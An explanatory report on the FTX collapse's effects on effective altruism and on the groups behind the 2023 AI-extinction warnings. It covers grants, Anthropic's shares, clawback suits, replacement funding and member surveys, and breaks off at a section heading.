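# How the FTX collapse affected effective altruist warnings about AI extinction in 2023

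## What did FTX have to do with effective altruism and AI risk?

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that held customers' deposits and let them trade digital currencies. Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded it in 2019. In early November 2022 it was valued at more than $30 billion, and by mid-month it was in bankruptcy proceedings (Blank and Hadley, *Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years*, 2024).

Bankman-Fried was also the best-known donor to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. EA donors were among the main funders of research on how to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. In the spring of 2023, less than seven months after the bankruptcy, groups linked to the movement published warnings that AI could escape human control or drive humanity extinct. Whether the scandal damaged those warnings depends partly on how closely FTX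 was connected to them, through ideas as well as money.

### From bed nets to AI

Effective altruism began by comparing charities. Its adherents argue that if one intervention saves many more lives per dollar than another, a donor should fund the better one, even if the people it helps live far away. Early on, they mostly funded cheap medical measures such as insecticide-treated nets against malaria, according to a New York Times report that Deccan Herald carried in November 2022. By then the movement had spread from philosophy students to programmers and hedge fund analysts. The Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, were giving much of their fortune to its causes, chiefly through Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in the field.

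The same reasoning applies to careers. A doctor does some good directly, but a banker who gives away most of a large salary might pay for many doctors. Effective altruists call this "earning to give". About ten years before the collapse, while Bankman-Fried was at university, he told the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, that he wanted to work on animal welfare. MacAskill suggested that he could do more good by making a lot of money and donating most of it. Bankman-Fried became a trader, then went into cryptocurrency, and for years he told journalists that he was making money in order to give it away. In October 2022 he told the New York Times that he would give the vast majority of his fortune to EA causes within 10 to 20 years.

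Effective altruism's case for bed nets extends to AI only with the addition of longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future of humanity is a key moral priority. MacAskill and another philosopher, Toby Ord, had pushed the movement in this direction, as Kahn (2022) explains in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*. The rough argument is that people who will live later matter as much as people alive now, and there may be vastly more of them. Human extinction would prevent all of those lives, so reducing its chance even slightly could do more good than almost anything else.

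Some invented numbers show how much work the size of the future does here. Suppose that a trillion people will live if humanity avoids extinction, and that a grant of $10 million lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million. The expected gain is

1/1,000,000 × 1,000,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives.

Saving a million lives with bed nets at about $5,000 each would cost $5 billion, so the grant looks 500 times better. The weak point is the one-in-a-million reduction in risk, which nobody can measure. If the true reduction were one in a trillion, the grant would save one life in expectation, and bed nets would save far more for the same money. One can also reject the first premise and hold that people who may never exist don't have a comparable claim on a donor's money. A longtermist will answer that an uncertain probability is still not zero, and that very few people were working on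 these risks.

AI was one of several possible causes of human extinction, along with engineered pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. It stood out because many effective altruists thought that a sufficiently capable system might pursue its own goals against human interests, but could also help solve most other problems. Kahn reports that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and several of the billionaires who financed the AI labs, believed AI would bring either a kind of utopia or extinction, whether or not they called themselves effective altruists. That belief makes it less odd that a donor worried about AI would put money into a company building it.

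"AI safety" was the usual name for work on preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Researchers who studied racist or sexist outputs, surveillance and other harms of systems already in use generally called their work "AI ethics", and many of them thought AI safety diverted money and talent from real victims to a hypothetical technology. Kahn, who thought the split unhelpful, called it "increasingly entrenched and bitter" in the week after FTX fell. The dispute predated the collapse, so critics in AI ethics already had reasons to distrust the people who later issued the extinction warnings.

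### Company shares and grants

Most of the money Bankman-Fried put into AI work was an investment in Anthropic, where he led a funding round that raised $580 million. Former OpenAI staff had founded the company, which presented itself as an AI safety and research company. Anthropic listed among the other investors Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, both senior figures in his businesses, and Jaan Tallinn, a Skype founder who gives much of his money to work on existential risk. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time and planned to spend the money on large-scale experiments.

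SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) reported the announcement of this round on 29 April 2022. Later notices, including one by the American Bankruptcy Institute, date FTX's $500 million investment to 2021. But Anthropic's only earlier round, in 2021, raised $124 million in total, too little to include that investment. The 2022 date is therefore the better one for the announcement, though FTX may have made some commitment earlier.

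The other route was philanthropy, through the FTX Foundation and its main programme for long-term causes, the Future Fund. FTX Future Fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022), dated 28 February in an archived copy, said the team would distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Safe development of AI came first in the fund's list of interests, followed by reducing catastrophic biological risks, though the team told a reader that the order did not indicate priority. Most of the money came from Bankman-Fried, with major contributions from Ellison, Singh and Gary Wang, another FTX executive.

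The fund gave money quickly and deliberately decentralised its decisions. A three-week open call drew about 1,700 applications. The fund also gave more than 100 outside people, called regrantors, discretionary budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars, and usually reviewed their proposals within 72 hours. By mid-2022 it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million. AI accounted for 76 of them but only about $20 million, less than the $34 million for effective altruism itself or the $30 million for biological and other catastrophes. Sixty of the 76 AI awards came through regrantors. FTX's AI philanthropy therefore consisted mostly of small grants, which affects who was exposed when the money stopped.

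The Future Fund said it had awarded $160 million by 1 September 2022, as Kahn reports in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (2022). In October, the FTX Foundation put its own giving at $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund, according to Deccan Herald. The *Future Fund* entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, gives around $100 million. Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) gives $190 million for the foundation and related nonprofits combined. The gap between $160 million and $90 million is probably the difference between awards and payments, since the fund spread some grants over several years. Nobody published a full reconciliation, and the New York Times could not establish how much of the October total had reached recipients.

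### The $530 million figure

The most widely repeated figure comes from the New York Times, which reported that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from the month after the bankruptcy, lists the two main parts as $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety.

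The sum is a misleading measure of what the AI safety field lost, because about 94% of it bought shares in Anthropic, which kept the money after the bankruptcy. The FTX estate, meaning the bankrupt company under its new management, still held about 7.8% of Anthropic when a court approved a sale of the stake in early 2024. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) listed the stake among the reasons customers might get their money back. Bitcoinist's *FTX offloads Anthropic shares in $450 million sale*, from a cryptocurrency trade site, puts the total proceeds at about $1.3 billion, more than twice the purchase price.

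Grants work differently. Charities still waiting for money the Future Fund had promised did not get it, and those already paid faced possible clawbacks, in which a bankrupt estate recovers money paid out before the bankruptcy. So the figure relevant to nonprofit work on AI risk is nearer $30 million, an average of a little over $400,000 for each of some 70 organisations, although actual grants varied a lot. That $30 million is part of the Future Fund's $160 million, so adding $530 million to $160 million counts the AI grants twice.

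People who learned that Bankman-Fried had put $530 million into Anthropic, an AI company with a safety mission, might well have drawn conclusions about AI safety, whatever the accounting. But the investment is evidence mainly of reputational risk, rather than lost income.

### The collapse

In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported on the financial ties between FTX and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. Customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay them. It had lent Alameda more than half of its $16 billion in deposits, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Scientist's *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

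The Future Fund's five team members, Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, Avital Balwit, Ketan Ramakrishnan and MacAskill, had resigned the day before. They wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the business behind the fund, and that it would probably be unable to honour many committed grants. Kahn dates the resignation to the Friday, but the New York Times and Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) give Thursday. Kahn also calls the group the fund's board, but the FTX Foundation's website listed a different board of Ellison, Wang and Singh, all colleagues of Bankman-Fried.

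The Future Fund had no reserve. A month before FTX collapsed, the New York Times asked Bankman-Fried whether he had set up an endowment. He said his giving was "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" because he did not have enough liquid wealth. The fund had lasted a little over eight months, and any prospect of it giving as much as $1 billion in a year ended with the exchange.

On the evening of 2 November 2023, a New York jury found Bankman-Fried guilty on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy after deliberating for about four hours. It was also the last day of the two-day AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the British government had gathered other governments and AI companies to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. On 28 March 2024 the judge sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. People inside and outside EA disagreed about whether the movement's ideas had encouraged the fraud.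 MacAskill maintained that anyone who committed the fraud had abandoned those ideas.

### The warnings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issued an open letter dated 22 March 2023, though most press coverage began a week later. The letter called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. Its main text warned of losing control of civilisation, and also of propaganda and job losses. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern machine learning. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics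 and nuclear war, without proposing any policy. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, in which the FTX estate still held its shares.

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 February 2022 | The Future Fund launches |
| 29 April 2022 | Anthropic announces the $580 million round that Bankman-Fried led |
| 1 September 2022 | The Future Fund's awards stand at $160 million |
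| 10 November 2022 | The Future Fund's team resigns |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy |
| 22 March 2023 | Date of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter |
| 30 May 2023 | The Center for AI Safety publishes its extinction statement |
| 1–2 November 2023 | The UK hosts the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park |
| 2 November 2023 | A jury convicts Bankman-Fried |
| 28 March 2024 | A judge sentences Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison |

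## Which groups behind the 2023 warnings had FTX money, and what did they lose?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), which published the extinction statement, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in the months before the bankruptcy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human interests, received $1.25 million. Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the statement, sold FTX $500 million of its shares. None of the three seems to have run short of money when FTX failed.

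A fourth recipient, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), fared worse. CFAR is a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques, and it was the legal home of Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums where many AI safety researchers publish. Lightcone had spent nearly all of its FTX money by the time the estate asked for it back, and the estate sued.

Besides these four, the table includes the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, and two other groups that spoke publicly about extinction in 2023: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, and Conjecture, a London start-up. Groups marked "Not checked" may have had FTX money.

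| Organisation | Received from FTX | Promised but lost | Returned or sued for | Role in the 2023 warnings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Center for AI Safety | At least $6.5 million, May to September 2022 | None found | Estate sought records in October 2023; outcome unclear | Published the extinction statement |
| Future of Life Institute | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Published the pause letter |
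| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a halt to advanced AI training |
| Alignment Research Center | $1.25 million | None found | Returned the grant, less costs | Published neither warning |
| Conjecture | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Published neither; its chief executive, Connor Leahy, argued publicly for limits on AI |
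| Anthropic | $500 million, for shares | None found | Returned nothing; the estate sold the shares | Its chief executive signed the extinction statement |
| Center for Applied Rationality and Lightcone | About $4.9 million, on the estate's count | Unclear; FTX approved a further $1.5 million in October 2022 | Estate sued in May 2024; apparently settled | Published neither warning |

### The Center for AI Safety

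CAIS opened in April 2022 and had five employees that year, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile built from the nonprofit's tax filings. It held a workshop on machine learning safety, ran a competition on detecting hidden flaws in AI models and started a fellowship for philosophers. FTX's payments began the next month and ran until September. They totaled about eight times the $816,760 that CAIS spent in all of 2022.

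Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* records a grant of $5,160,000 to CAIS for general support in November, the month of the bankruptcy. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2023)* records another $4,025,729 in April 2023. Good Ventures is the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna fund much of what Open Philanthropy recommends. By the time CAIS published its statement on 30 May 2023, Open Philanthropy had awarded it about $9.2 million in seven months, more than the known FTX total.

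CAIS reported revenue of only $6.66 million for 2022, which cannot include both the FTX payments and the November grant in full, since together they come to at least $11.66 million. The revenue may have been nearly all FTX money, with the November grant reaching CAIS the following year. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another profile compiled from tax filings, fits this explanation, since it places both large Good Ventures grants in 2023. But Open Philanthropy also gave CAIS $1,433,000, mostly for the philosophy fellowship, and that sum plus the November grant makes $6.59 million, which is just as close to the reported revenue. If those grants made up the revenue, the FTX money must have gone through another organisation or been recorded in some other way.

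CAIS ended 2022 with $5.94 million in assets. If its revenue came from FTX, the estate might reclaim almost everything it owned. If the revenue came from Open Philanthropy, the assets were safer, although CAIS might still have owed the estate $6.5 million. Either way, CAIS held enough to cover several years of spending at its 2022 level, even before the April grant.

The estate began questioning CAIS after the statement appeared. Its lawyers spoke to CAIS by telephone on 22 August 2023 and exchanged emails with it between 2 and 6 October, but CAIS would not voluntarily account for the payments. The lawyers sent a formal request on 10 October and got no reply. On 25 October they asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena, according to PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023). Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation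 Information* (2023) reported that they wanted contracts as well as payment records.

A subpoena compels someone to hand over information. The estate was not yet suing CAIS for the $6.5 million, and it did not accuse CAIS of taking part in the fraud. This account comes only from the estate, since CAIS had not answered PYMNTS's request for comment. Recipients also commonly stayed silent as a legal tactic. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, said every bankruptcy lawyer he interviewed told him to wait before responding to the estate.

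How the claim ended is unclear. CAIS may have settled privately, as dozens of nonprofits did, or signed an agreement that gave the estate more time to sue. The estate may instead have let the claim lapse. The deadline to sue passed in November 2024, so if the estate neither sued nor got an extension, CAIS should be safe from a clawback in American courts.

### How the estate can reclaim a charitable grant

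When a company files for bankruptcy, its new managers have to collect whatever they can for its creditors. Section 548 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets them cancel certain transfers from the two years before the filing, and state laws often reach further back. These transfers can include donations that a charity has already spent. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so every grant that the Future Fund made falls within the two years.

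The managers can try to show either that the company made the transfer intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it was insolvent at the time and did not get reasonably equivalent value in return. Donors aren't paid for gifts, so disputes over them are mostly about insolvency. Neither argument requires the charity to have known about a fraud.

Acting in good faith gives a charity little protection from clawbacks. A supplier who sold the company office chairs in good faith can usually keep the payment because the company got chairs in return, but a donation involves no such exchange. A 1998 US law protects ordinary donations, such as regular gifts to a church, but it covers only gifts by individuals, within certain limits, and doesn't apply if the donor intended to defraud creditors. Money from FTX's companies wasn't covered because it didn't come from individuals, and the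 fraud would probably have excluded it too. People who received grants from a charity that FTX had funded, rather than from FTX directly, may have had an extra defence.

So the charity in the example may owe the full $1 million even though it has only $100,000 left. The managers usually start with a letter demanding repayment, and the charity can pay, refuse or offer part of the sum. If they need longer to negotiate, they can sign a tolling agreement, which pauses the deadline for a lawsuit. Otherwise the managers must sue within two years of the bankruptcy, and a demand letter does not extend that period, as *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explained to grantees. Even if the managers win, they may collect very little from a charity with no money, so a partial settlement can suit both sides.

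Some recipients think this is unfair. Habryka called the law "kind of broken" and said that judges who had ruled against charities had asked for changes. He suggested extending the 1998 protection to gifts from companies and foundations. Another commenter on the EA Forum disagreed because the charity had at least got something for its cause, while FTX's customers had got nothing. Strong protection would also tempt the owners of a failing company to give its money to causes they liked before creditors could reach it. That is a serious objection in this case, given how fast the Future Fund gave money away. But it leaves open how a grantee with no access to FTX's books could have protected itself, other than by not spending the money.

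### Who paid the money back

The estate made most of its recoveries without going to court. Its lawyers worked down a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations, starting with the largest, and concluded that the smallest would cost more to recover than they were worth. By the spring of 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million this way from over 50 nonprofits. Molly, who wrote on the EA Forum for Open Philanthropy's legal team, took these facts from the report of an independent examiner the court had appointed that March. She warned grantees not to rely on small grants being left alone, since she knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received demand letters.

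The average recovery was no more than $1.4 million, but the amounts varied widely. Effective Ventures, the umbrella charity for several EA organisations, agreed to pay the estate $26.8 million, equal to everything it had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation. The British part of the charity returned $4.2 million, according to a Charity Commission finding quoted in *Habryka's Quick takes*, leaving about $22.5 million for the American part. If the examiner's $70 million includes that settlement, as it probably does, Effective Ventures supplied more than a third of the total. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research on existential risk, also returned all of its FTX money in a settlement.

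Soon after the bankruptcy, and before anyone demanded repayment, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced that its $1.25 million from FTX belonged morally, if not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. It said it would set the money aside until it could work out how to return it. In *Funding from FTX* (2022), ARC called this a fairly easy decision, because it had not spent most of the grant and had other supporters who would fill the gap. It thought the moral question was harder for groups that had already spent the money on projects they would not otherwise have started. In 2024 ARC paid the money to the estate, less legal and administrative costs.

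### The suit against the Center for Applied Rationality

PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that FTX's estate sued CFAR, Lightcone Infrastructure, a company that owned Lightcone's property, and the FTX Foundation on 13 May 2024. The estate sought about $4.9 million. Longterm Wiki, which relays the Guardian's reporting on the court papers, breaks this down into a $2 million grant in March 2022 and 14 wire transfers worth $2.9 million between March and October 2022. It also mentions a $1 million deposit on the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that Lightcone bought.

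Habryka disputed the size of the claim. He said Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and spent almost all of it by the time FTX collapsed, mainly on shared offices and on the forums LessWrong and AI Alignment Forum. He regarded the $1 million as FTX's own deposit, which Lightcone never held. The property sale had closed on 4 November 2022, one week before the bankruptcy, and FTX was then due to get the deposit back. He said the title company could not reach anyone at FTX and still held the money when the estate sued. The grants and the deposit total about $5 million, so the two sides roughly agree on the payments but disagree about whether Lightcone is responsible for the deposit.

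Before the suit, Lightcone had offered to settle for a large share of its assets, which Habryka put at between $700,000 and $900,000. Another forum member calculated that this came to about 17.5 cents per dollar of grants. Habryka said the estate rejected the offer without making a counteroffer. He admitted that he had ignored some of the estate's messages in 2023 on the advice of lawyers, advice he came to think was a mistake.

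He also tried to raise money to repay the estate. Open Philanthropy declined to contribute. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone's other main funder, gave barely enough in its 2023 round to cover existing bills. Lightcone ran out of money early in 2023 and remained in the red until about the third quarter. Lightcone maintained much of the field's online infrastructure, and it was short of cash during the months of both warnings, partly because of FTX and partly because it had renovated the hotel.

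The case seems to have ended in a settlement, though the evidence is thin. CinnasVerses, a pseudonymous commenter on a discussion site, quotes Lightcone thanking "Jaan and SFC" for helping to pay for one, but the quotation gives no amount. "Jaan" is presumably Jaan Tallinn, the Anthropic investor. Lightcone survived, and in *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, a later fundraising appeal, Habryka described it as running both forums and a campus of about 30,000 square feet in Berkeley.

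The estate sued other nonprofits before the deadline. It was still pursuing its suit against the Goodly Institute, which has no evident connection with the 2023 warnings, when a judge ruled on the institute's motion to dismiss in February 2026 (Delaware Bankruptcy Court, *Memorandum Order Regarding Defendants Motion to Dismiss the Complaint*, 2026). But the estate gave up some larger claims, agreeing in July 2025 to drop six suits over roughly $28.75 million in donations to political organisations (Wittenberg, *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11*, 2025).

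### Anthropic

Anthropic had nothing to repay because it had sold shares, which now belonged to the estate. In February 2024 Judge John Dorsey approved a procedure for selling them, after the estate reached a compromise with a group of customers who had objected. The estate sold about two-thirds of the stake that March for $884 million, to buyers including Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, and Jane Street, Bankman-Fried's former employer. It sold the remaining 15 million shares in June at $30 each, or about $450 million. These details come from a commentator's article, *Sam Bankman-Fried May Be The Best Venture Capitalist In Prison History* (2026), and fit the known total of about $1.3 billion.

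That was roughly nineteen times what the estate had collected from nonprofits. By early 2024, the rising value of the Anthropic stake and of cryptocurrencies had made clawbacks less urgent, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's news summary, and a lawyer for the estate had told the court that it expected to repay customers in full. Anthropic's growth therefore probably eased the pressure on nonprofits that were warning about AI, but too late to help them in 2023, when the value of the stake was uncertain and customers still faced large losses.

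Through the bankruptcy, Anthropic lost a rich shareholder who might have invested again, but other investors replaced him within a year. Amazon agreed in September 2023 to invest up to $4 billion, and Google agreed the next month to invest up to $2 billion. Anthropic's chief executive had signed the extinction statement four months before the Amazon deal, so the company did not need that money to speak out.

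### Replacement funding

In the weeks after the collapse, people at several AI groups that FTX had funded said anonymously that they feared clawbacks, according to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. The groups also had to replace a funder that had promised to keep giving. Open Philanthropy quickly provided replacement funding to CAIS and ARC.

ARC's new grant was for $1,250,000 over two years, the same sum it had decided to return. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center — General Support (November 2022)* dates the grant to the month of the bankruptcy. Open Philanthropy described it as general support following an earlier grant in March 2022 and did not mention FTX, but the matching amount and the date make it likely that Open Philanthropy was replacing the FTX money. If so, it in effect enabled ARC to return its FTX grant while refusing to finance Lightcone's repayment. The difference may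 be that ARC still had the FTX money, so a new grant would pay for research, whereas a grant to Lightcone for repayment would have gone straight to the estate.

In April 2023 Open Philanthropy also gave the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, $5.5 million to study risks from advanced AI, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In November 2022 it had given $1.5 million to a training programme for AI safety researchers. Together with its grants to ARC and CAIS, including $1.87 million to CAIS in October 2023, these awards total about $19.3 million in twelve months. The Future Fund had made about $20 million in AI awards by mid-2022.

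Those two numbers are not enough to tell whether total AI safety funding rose, fell or stayed level between 2022 and 2023. Open Philanthropy would have made some of these grants anyway, and the list leaves out most of its other AI grants in both years. A proper comparison would also include private donors' gifts and count the Future Fund's money when groups received it rather than when the fund announced it. Open Philanthropy's grants did replace FTX's money at the two nonprofits in the table that are known to have received it directly for AI work.

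This left the groups more dependent on one funder. Good Ventures supplied about 70% of the grants to CAIS that Grantable found for 2023 and 2024 ($9.2 million of $13 million). According to Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, the October 2023 grant was an "exit grant", which Open Philanthropy intended to be its last, and would cover about a year of operations. Open Philanthropy made it in the same month as the estate's subpoena motion, but nothing links the two decisions. CAIS also found other donors, including the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which gave $2.5 million.

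### Did the losses make it harder to issue warnings?

The FTX collapse almost certainly did not leave the groups behind the two main warnings too short of money to issue them. An open letter needs a small staff, a website and, above all, well-known people willing to sign it. CAIS had spent less than $1 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy had since awarded it more than ten times that amount. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show $11.8 million in total assets at the end of 2022, seven weeks after the bankruptcy, including $11.4 million in investments. The institute published the pause letter less than three months later.

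The institute's assets fell from $11.8 million at the start of 2023 to $1.8 million at the end. The balance sheet doesn't show whether this was a delayed effect of FTX's collapse or whether the institute spent the money or transferred it. The fall can't have prevented the 2023 letter, because the institute still had the $11.8 million at the start of that year.

FTX more plausibly increased the capacity to issue warnings. Its payments reached CAIS in the organisation's first months, when it had five employees and little record to show other donors. If CAIS could use that money to hire and plan, FTX helped to build the organisation that published the extinction statement. The estate's claim to the money threatened this gain but did not remove it before the statement came out in May 2023, because the estate did not go to court until October. CAIS might have grown just as fast on Open Philanthropy's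 money alone, though, since the November grant was nearly as large.

The losses probably did more damage to work that would have supported the warnings. Lightcone had months of financial trouble, and the Future Fund's small grants had gone largely to individuals and young projects, which were less likely than CAIS to find a replacement within weeks. Some of these projects presumably shrank or stopped, but without a list of the abandoned ones nobody can say how many would have contributed to public advocacy. The larger loss was the money that had not yet been promised. Even a small share of the $1 billion the Future Fund had said it could spend in a year would have paid for many more researchers, campaigners and policy staff than the groups had in 2023. Bankman-Fried might never have given it, since his fortune depended on customers' deposits, so it is a loss only compared with the plans people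 had made before November 2022.

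## How did the collapse change effective altruism and the way AI risk groups presented themselves?

Many people who worked on AI risk in 2023 had come to it through effective altruism. Members lost trust in the movement after November 2022, though those who cared most about long-term risks lost the least. This loss of trust could deprive AI risk groups of recruits and donors, including people who still agreed with the warnings. Some leaders of these groups avoided the movement's name, which could now be a liability.

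### Trust inside the movement

The 2022 EA Survey, a regular questionnaire for members of the movement, was already open when FTX failed. Rethink Priorities, the research organisation that runs it, added questions about the crisis with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), and 1,312 people answered them in December 2022. *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports that respondents' average satisfaction with the movement was 0.54 points lower on a ten-point scale than they remembered it being at the start of November. The median fell from 8 to 7.

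*How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a June 2023 summary for members, reports that satisfaction with the movement fell by between 0.5 and 1 point, to about 7.5 out of 10. One commenter broke down the answers of the 951 people who had rated their satisfaction for both before and after the collapse. Satisfaction fell for 43% of them, stayed the same for 53% and rose for 4%. Of those whose satisfaction fell, two-thirds dropped one point and about one in ten dropped three or more. If the unchanged group split evenly between slightly less and slightly more satisfied, about 69% would say they had been happier with the movement before the collapse. Another commenter thought half a point was a lot, because people who rate a community at 3 out of 10 rarely stay to answer its surveys, and scores in practice run from about 7 to 9.5.

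These figures depend on how accurately people remembered their feelings from about a month earlier. Members answered the survey both before and after the collapse, which provides a check. Those who answered afterwards averaged about 7.0, compared with 7.16 for everyone who took part that year. This gap is smaller than the one people recalled, but including the later group in the 7.16 average narrows it.

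Trust fell more than general satisfaction. Thirty-one per cent of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in EA public figures or leaders other than those who worked at FTX and Alameda. The crisis had given 58% concerns about the movement's central organisations and 55% concerns about its community and norms, but only 25% had new concerns about its principles. Thirty-eight per cent said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA publicly.

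Members who gave higher priority to AI risk, biosecurity, nuclear security and other existential risks were less concerned on every question. They trusted the central organisations more and were less likely to say they would avoid associating with EA. Longtermists may already have trusted the leadership more, since several of its best-known figures had argued for longtermism. The survey did not single out staff of AI risk groups, and Rethink Priorities cautioned that the most upset members might have been more eager to respond or might already have left EA. Still, the members AI risk groups mainly drew on seem to have stayed fairly loyal.

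### Fewer pledges and subscribers

People may complain about a movement without changing what they do for it. In October 2023, one member compiled the activity figures that EA organisations publish and found a break in most of them around November 2022. The pledges in the table are promises made through Giving What We Can to give 10% of one's income to effective charities. EA Funds lets donors give to a cause and have specialists choose the grants.

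| Measure | Before the collapse | After the collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EA Newsletter subscribers | Gained about 290 a month from June 2020 | Lost about 150 a month to September 2023 |
| New giving pledges | 2022 level | About 70% lower in 2023 |
| Donors to EA Funds | Year-on-year growth in every month since 2017 | Down about 10% in early 2023 and 20% by September |
| Rise in EA Funds donors from November to December | 36% on average over five years | 6% in 2022 |
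| Monthly logged-in users of the EA Forum | Up 143% in the year to October 2022 | Almost unchanged in the year to August 2023 |

Commenters questioned whether FTX was the cause, since inflation had squeezed donors' budgets and cryptocurrency holders had become poorer. The compiler replied that both problems were too old to explain a break in that month. Bitcoin had lost about two-thirds of its value between November 2021 and October 2022, and US inflation had been high since spring 2021, yet the number of donors had kept growing. A fall in crypto prices also wouldn't make people spend less time on a discussion forum.

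The reply is weaker against another explanation, which is that many EA organisations, including CEA, reduced or paused their outreach after the collapse. A newsletter that nobody promotes will lose subscribers even if no reader is disillusioned. The compiler accepted that this might explain the newsletter but thought it a poor explanation for the forum. Some of the Future Fund's grants had also gone to effective altruism itself, so FTX may have paid for some of the growth that stopped when it failed.

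The comparison year was also unusual, because MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* brought the movement a burst of publicity in the late summer of 2022. A staff member at 80,000 Hours, an EA organisation that gives career advice, argued that several measures had only returned to their levels of 2021 or early 2022. The compiler replied that a return to normal growth would have been gradual, whereas the forum went from rapid growth to none and the newsletter from years of steady gains to losses. Another reader added that public interest in AI risk had soared in 2023, which should have helped a movement known for worrying about AI, so flat numbers were worse than they looked.

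The figures from 80,000 Hours held up much better. Its website traffic, newsletter sign-ups, podcast listening and applications for advice dipped in the first half of 2023, but the compiler agreed that they showed no large effect from FTX. The staff member thought this was probably because 80,000 Hours had three people working on outreach, more than any other EA organisation she knew of. If so, part of the decline elsewhere came from organisations doing less outreach. This matters for AI risk because 80,000 Hours was one of the movement's main routes into that work.

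Donors also seem to have distinguished between the movement and its causes. The June 2023 summary reports anecdotal observations from fundraisers for organisations connected with Effective Ventures. The fundraisers thought fundraising for particular causes had hardly suffered, apart from the loss of FTX as a donor, while fundraising for community building had suffered mildly or moderately. A couple of large donors had become more cautious about funding movement building, and a few others were giving more to fill the gap. One organisation reported more interest from donors, possibly because longtermist causes had become better known.

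### Later surveys and a partial recovery

A smaller follow-up survey of 398 people ran from 11 December 2023 to 3 January 2024. Average satisfaction was 6.77, slightly below the 6.99 in the weeks after the collapse. Of the respondents, 39% were less engaged than a year earlier and 29% were more engaged.

Three-quarters of the respondents gave reasons for being dissatisfied. Of these, 13% named FTX as a very important reason, while 16% named the movement's heavy focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. Members therefore objected to the emphasis behind the 2023 warnings about as often as they objected to the scandal. The objection to that emphasis predated FTX, so not all of the movement's troubles in 2023 can be attributed to Bankman-Fried.

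Average satisfaction in the full 2024 survey was 7.11, close to the 7.26 of 2020, and respondents who gave AI risk a high priority again tended to be more satisfied. People who have left a movement seldom answer its surveys, so the average can recover because unhappy members have left.

Activity figures suggest that effective altruism was recovering by 2025. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of people taking part in the Centre for Effective Altruism's (CEA's) programmes grew by 20–25% at every level of involvement, after two years of moderate decline. CEA had aimed for 7.5–10% and says it did not increase its spending. It was assessing its own work, but pledges to Giving What We Can also rose. Giving What We Can counted about 600 new 10% pledges in 2023 and 900 in 2024, and its *2025 Impact evaluation* reports a further rise of 24%, to roughly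 1,100. If the 70% fall applied to the whole of 2023, there would have been around 2,000 new pledges in 2022, well above the 2025 figure.

### AI risk groups and the EA label

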